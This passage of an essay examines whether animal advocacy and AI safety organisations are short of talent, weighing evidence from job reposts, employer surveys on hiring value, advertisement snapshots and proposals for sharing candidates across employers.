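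The cause of the difference is harder to establish because of how Animal Advocacy Careers defined high-impact jobs. It counted jobs at organisations funded by Open Philanthropy or the EA Animal Welfare Fund, "plus skill bottlenecks", which seems to mean that it chose jobs partly because they needed skills it already considered scarce. If so, the definition would almost guarantee a high reposting rate. The figures would confirm that employers struggle to fill the jobs they report as hard to fill, but they wouldn't show that the most valuable jobs in general are hard to fill.

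A repost also doesn't prove that the first round failed. The employer may have hired someone who soon left, or may want a second person in the same kind of job. When the first round did fail, the reason could be low pay or an unrealistic standard. Counting reposts can also miss failed rounds, since an employer that finds nobody suitable may give up, settle for a weaker candidate or ask around privately. An organisation with a large grant can afford to advertise again, while a poorer one may drop the job. To count as evidence of unmet demand, the data would need to record whether the first round ended without a hire, how many people applied, and what the job paid.

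Animal Advocacy Careers had been cautious about this kind of evidence before. In *Effective Animal Advocacy Nonprofit Roles Spot-Check*, Harris (2020) compared the jobs that 27 animal organisations were advertising with the jobs their staff held. If fundraising makes up a larger share of the advertisements than of the staff, fundraisers may be hard to find. Harris called the results only "weak evidence" that fundraising and operations roles were hard to fill. Campaigning and research roles seemed easier to fill.

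The weakness comes from counting advertisements at one moment. The number visible on a given day is roughly the number of jobs that open each month multiplied by the number of months each stays open. Ten fundraising advertisements could mean that ten jobs open every month and take one month to fill, or that two open every month and take five months to fill. Only the second case suggests a shortage of fundraisers.

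According to *Effective animal advocacy bottlenecks surveys*, leaders and hiring managers at animal nonprofits named lack of money as a key bottleneck, closely followed by a lack of qualified applicants. They had the most trouble hiring for senior management, fundraising, and government, policy or legal work. A more recent post, *The management capacity gap in animal advocacy*, predicts that management will become the field's limiting factor, partly because people step into leadership out of necessity and get little time or support to learn it.

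The staff member who supplied the reposting data agreed with much of what Ball had said. The movement had more talented people than a few years earlier, and too few high-impact jobs to absorb them. Animal Advocacy Careers had therefore started promoting policy work and earning to give alongside nonprofit jobs. The staff member saw the number of talented people and the gaps in particular skills as separate problems.

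Employers can attract many applicants and still struggle to fill a role, partly because they want several things at once. The staff member listed seniority, fit with the organisation's culture, the right mindset, the right to work in the region, acceptance of the salary, and relevant skills and experience. Suppose a job draws 300 applicants, half of them meet each of these six requirements, and meeting one doesn't make a person more likely to meet another. The employer could then expect fewer than five people to meet all six (300 × 0.5⁶ ≈ 4.7). If only 40% met each requirement, it could expect about one. More people would qualify in practice if requirements such as seniority and skill went together, as they tend to, but a long list can still rule out most of a large pool.

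### What employers think the best candidate is worth

Ball thought most jobs in the movement, such as communications or fundraising, were ordinary enough that many applicants could do them well. Employers that spend months choosing the best person evidently think the choice matters more than she thought. A commenter pointed her to a survey that had tried to estimate the monetary value of that choice.

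In *Meta Coordination Forum (2024) / Talent Need Survey*, Moss and Sleegers (2025) asked people who lead or fund organisations that support the movement to imagine a typical hiring round. They asked how much money the organisation would need to receive to make up for hiring its second choice instead of its first, and how much to make up for leaving the post empty. The median answers come from the comment on Ball's post.

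| What the respondents valued | Junior | Senior |
|---|---|---|
| First choice over second choice, median | $50,000 | $225,000 |
| First choice over second choice, mean | $88,737 | $455,278 |
| Filling the post over leaving it empty, mean | $272,222 | $1,450,000 |

The means are much higher than the medians because a few respondents gave very large figures.

Ball gave the survey no weight, partly because she mistakenly thought it had seven respondents. It had 25, all at the forum, and the seven belonged to a separate, shorter survey of other organisations. Not all 25 answered these questions. If the answers were in round thousands, the published means are consistent with 18 or 19 answers to each question. This is still a small group, and the organisers had chosen that year's guests mainly for discussions of branding and funding.

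The respondents had 30 minutes for the whole survey. Two said afterwards that they had felt rushed, and one was especially cautious about the monetary values, having seen little discussion of how to estimate them. Moss noted that such surveys had produced very high values for years, even when the questions were worded differently. If the values were misleading, he suspected social desirability (giving answers that reflect well on oneself) more than confusion about the questions.

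By the mean figures, the gap between first and second choice is about a third of the value of filling the post. A commenter on Ball's post argued that an employer should then be roughly indifferent between its first choice working two-thirds of the time and its second choice working full-time, at the same total cost, which the commenter found hard to believe for most jobs. Respondents had probably seen their first choices at work, but not the runners-up. Someone who has just spent months selecting a person also has reasons to believe the choice mattered.

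The same commenter thought that hiring rounds might not reliably find the best candidate. The SAT, the American college entrance test, has many questions and has been refined for decades, but the commenter estimated that the standard error of the difference between two scores is still about 40 to 45 points on a scale from 200 to 800, too much to identify the single best student in a good group. Employers score fewer tasks, and more subjectively. The commenter argued that if employers ran the same round five times and got three or four different winners, the winner of any one run would be unlikely to be far better than the runner-up.

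A rough statistical correction for this is to multiply the measured gap between two candidates by the test's reliability, which is 1 for a perfect measure and 0 for pure noise. The result is the best estimate of the real gap. With a reliability of 0.5, a measured difference worth $50,000 shrinks to $25,000. Employers that had already allowed for noise in their answers would not need the correction, but nothing in the question prompted them to allow for it.

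The commenter who had cited the survey argued that the respondents were comparing two finalists who had both passed a long selection process. Without that process, an employer might hire its tenth choice and lose much more. Even a slightly worse hire could easily take up more than 60 hours of colleagues' time a year. This is a reason to select carefully, but it doesn't show that good candidates are rare. The commenter acknowledged that the movement could have more talent than it needs and still be right to run intensive hiring rounds.

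The value employers place on their second-choice candidate is better evidence of whether they want more staff than the gap in value between their first and second choices. Moss and Sleegers report that the median value of a junior second choice, compared with leaving the post empty, was $95,000. They noted that this was close to what a junior hire costs an organisation once management time and taxes are included, so hiring the second choice might often not be worthwhile. On that reading, employers turn away capable junior applicants because their work is worth about what it costs. The mean value of a senior second choice was much higher, at almost $1 million. However, respondents weren't told whether to subtract the salary saved by leaving a post empty, and some may have done so while others did not.

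Survey respondents also rated how valuable it would be to recruit for various skills over the next five years. Leadership and strategy scored highest, averaging 6.8 out of 7, and management, government expertise and media experience also scored highly. Philosophical training scored lowest, averaging 3.0, and generalist research, forecasting, quantitative skills and software development were also near the bottom.

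Respondents rated how valuable each skill was, not how scarce, though people in the 2025 discussion used this ranking as a list of shortages. A skill can score highly because every organisation depends on it, even if plenty of people have it. The commenter who cited the ranking did give some evidence of scarcity from experience, saying there were dozens or hundreds of people they would be keen to hire as researchers, but very few who could develop and carry out a research strategy without supervision. This fits 80,000 Hours' 2018 clarification that fields tend to lack particular skills rather than talent in general.

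### Posts that AI safety employers struggled to fill

Coefficient Giving's technical team provides the most direct account of unmet demand for staff in AI safety. When the organisation offered Jake Mendel a job in 2024, it told him that it had no other candidate left if he declined. Mendel (2025) wrote in *Three positive updates I made about technical grantmaking at Coefficient Giving* that the team now wanted three or four more grantmakers and might well not find them. It had only three people investigating grants, although its giving had more than tripled in a year.

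Mendel thought the main reason was that fewer people applied than outsiders might expect. The team wanted people who could succeed as researchers, and most such people would rather do research. People with a wide network and good knowledge of the field already had jobs they liked. Some strong researchers applied but lacked other qualities the job needed.

Mendel expected the hiring bar to be slightly lower than before, but thought that lowering it a lot would do diffuse, long-term harm. He acknowledged, much as Eli Rose had in 2023, that the team might be getting this trade-off wrong. Mendel was trying to attract applicants, so he had a reason to stress how hard they would be to replace, and he gave no applicant count. But he identified a funded job, a shortage of candidates and the work that would go undone. Most accounts of a talent shortage include at most two of these.

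The shortage may also have depended on how the job was set up. A commenter on Mendel's post had sent the team a list of about ten people who might make good grantmakers. Many of them didn't want to leave their research or other roles, but would have been interested in distributing some of the money on the side. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* reports that another funder, Longview Philanthropy, went from four grantmakers to ten in a year.

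For the rest of the field, most of the evidence comes from asking employers. In 80,000 Hours' *Survey results* (2025), Conor Barnes summarised answers from 38 people who run leading AI safety organisations. They struggled to find great chiefs of staff, people with policy experience, Mandarin speakers, and European citizens who knew about AI. He didn't say how many respondents named each group, how many posts were open, or for how long.

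A large applicant pool does little to meet these needs unless it includes people with the specific attributes required, such as European citizenship. However, the respondents thought some of the gaps could be closed fairly quickly. They considered one to three years of policy experience enough to be useful in a policy role, and several said a talented person could learn enough about AI safety for a non-research job from an introductory course or fellowship. If they are right, many suitable people may already work in governments and companies but either haven't heard of these jobs or don't want them.

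Pay is one reason candidates might not want these roles. The training organisation BlueDot spoke to hiring managers in research, policy and communications for *We asked 10+ AI safety orgs about their hiring needs*. The managers mainly struggled to find people who could lead work independently and cared deeply about the risks from AI. The employers had fewer than 50 staff and couldn't match the salaries of large technology companies, so they looked for people with motives other than money. By Behar's stricter definition, an employer that pays below the market and can't recruit isn't talent-constrained. BlueDot also has an interest in the answer, since it recommends its own free course as the way into the field.

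The interviews that MATS Research conducted in late 2025 help explain why a capable applicant the employer doesn't know can fail to fill one of these gaps. Employers with too few senior staff to supervise new people said they couldn't risk a hiring mistake. They therefore gave more weight to having worked with a candidate, or to a recommendation from a trusted colleague, than to credentials, interviews or even publications. Some found a three-month fellowship too short to distinguish independent researchers from those who did well only under close supervision. Without the right referee, these employers have much difficulty telling a suitable applicant from an unsuitable one.

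Interviewees described different gaps in different kinds of work. Technical employers wanted "research taste", the ability to choose promising questions and set priorities without constant guidance, and AI companies wanted people who could navigate large codebases. In governance, many technically strong candidates didn't understand how government institutions work, which people mostly learn by working in them. A few large organisations could have used more staff, but internal headcount limits prevented them from hiring.

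In 2021, Abraham Rowe, then chief operating officer of Rethink Priorities, reported no shortage of operations candidates there. He later helped run several dozen hiring rounds for about 15 organisations. In *Recruitment is extremely important and impactful*, Rowe (2025) describes employers that had hundreds or thousands of candidates for each role but were still "somewhat to moderately unhappy" with their candidate pools. Because both observations concern the same employers, this is stronger evidence than one employer's applicant count combined with another's complaint. However, Rowe was generalising from experience rather than reporting results for each round.

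Rowe added that organisations find it extremely hard to hire and keep good recruiters. That leaves open whether the candidates were unsuitable or the employers couldn't recognise suitable ones. A commenter on *New talent is coming to AI safety* blamed the employers. The commenter wrote that staff without recruiting expertise often run the hiring and have no written standard for a good candidate, so they become afraid of making a mistake and favour people they already know.

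*Talent Constraints in AI Safety* describes two more ways applicant and vacancy counts can mislead. Several fellowships had plenty of applicants but accepted fewer people than they had room for, which suggests that they would rather leave places empty than lower their standards. At MATS, by contrast, mentors had approved more people than it could take. A shortage can also go uncounted when an organisation can't find a new leader and one of its researchers takes over out of duty, which closes the vacancy without a suitable person having filled it. The overview found almost no public information about hiring needs at policy organisations.

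AIS Hiring Snapshot's *The entry-level cliff in AI safety hiring* (2026) collected all 69 jobs that eight AI safety organisations were advertising through their own hiring systems on 17 June. About 46% had an explicitly senior title, such as director or chief of staff. Only 6%, or about four jobs, had a junior title or asked for no more than two years' experience. Only 11 of the 69 stated a minimum number of years, and the median of those minimums was four.

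The snapshot fits the claim that employers mostly want experienced people, but it has the same weakness as the 2020 spot-check. Suppose an organisation opens one senior and one junior post every month, and the senior posts take five months to fill while the junior ones take one. On a typical day it would advertise five senior posts and one junior post, although it hires equal numbers of each. The 46% could therefore reflect strong demand for senior staff, slow hiring, or both. Repeating the count every week would show how long each post stayed open, which none of the surveys of AI safety employers report.

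### Sharing candidates between employers

If strong runners-up and unhappy employers exist at the same time, introducing them might help both. Ball proposed that an employer looking for a communications manager start with the directory kept by High Impact Professionals, a careers organisation. The employer would contact 10 to 15 people in the directory, interview a handful and make an offer, holding an open round only if that failed.

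A hiring manager replied that someone still has to screen the people on such a list, and that relying on networks favours "people like us". The pool may also be too small. 80,000 Hours (2026) reported that, in searches it ran for employers, about half the people eventually hired had never been in its candidate database. An employer that looked only in the database would have missed them, though it might have found someone equally good there.

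Ball and the Animal Advocacy Careers staff member also argued about cost. The staff member estimated that a bad hire costs an organisation three to five times as much as a hiring round. On that estimate, if hiring through a network saves the whole cost of a round, it is cheaper unless it raises the chance of a bad hire by more than 20 to 33 percentage points. Ball put the threshold at 15 to 20%. Neither had evidence of how much the chance would rise. The calculation also ignores merely adequate hires, whom an employer would expect to improve on by searching more widely.

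Others wanted to keep open rounds but share the results. *More sharing of top candidates*, a High Impact Professionals memo written for the 2025 Meta Coordination Forum, urged employers to refer finalists they had liked but not hired to other employers. *Reforming talent acquisition processes within EA* (2026) proposed that several employers hold a single competition. The competition would select only as many people as there were jobs, and a language model under human supervision would match each person to a job. Those not selected could keep their test results on a shared platform.

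The proposal cites research by Rowe, who found about 20 organisations willing to pool at least some of their hiring. He estimated that this would save them 500 to 1,350 hours a year in total, or about 25 to 68 each. That is small compared with the 400 hours of staff time the Effective Altruism Foundation spent on its 2018 hiring round. Applicants might save more, since they could take one set of tests instead of several.

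Coefficient Giving, High Impact Professionals and Rowe's firm, Good Structures, had already discussed a common application. They concluded that it would be extremely hard to do well, because employers look for very different things even in operations jobs, which almost every organisation has. The proposal's author disagreed, guessing that separate hiring rounds might improve a candidate's fit from 90% to 95%, too little to justify the time. The disagreement also affects the dispute over scarcity, because if operations jobs differ so much, a runner-up at one organisation may be unsuitable at the next, and both could have trouble hiring from the same long list of applicants. Employers are overlooking people whom others have already tested if the jobs are mostly alike.

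The author, a recruiter, receives far more excellent applications than there are places, and acknowledges in the proposal that better matching wouldn't solve the shortage of jobs for the people who want them.

One applicant's record from 2026 shows how hard it is for outsiders to tell these cases apart. *Why I won't wait for my dream EA role* describes about 25 applications that led to 14 first interviews, 11 tests or trials, and no offer. The applicant had previously spent three years designing, building and selling shelters against mirror bacteria, a hypothetical biological threat. The most successful applications were for jobs in fieldbuilding (bringing people into a field and supporting them), operations, and chief-of-staff work. Chiefs of staff were among the people the 38 AI safety leaders had found hardest to hire.

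After comparing this record with other job-seekers' posts, the author assumed that an offer would take about 50 applications. If each application independently had a 2% chance of success, 25 applications would produce no offer about 60% of the time, so the outcome would not be surprising. In a simple spreadsheet, taking a job that employers found hard to fill still came out better than waiting for an ideal one.

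The author suspected that some employers had noticed the job wasn't quite the one the author wanted, but didn't say whether those employers hired somebody else or left the jobs empty. If they hired somebody else, at least two people were close to good enough for a supposedly hard-to-fill role. Otherwise, they turned down a strong candidate while they still needed someone.
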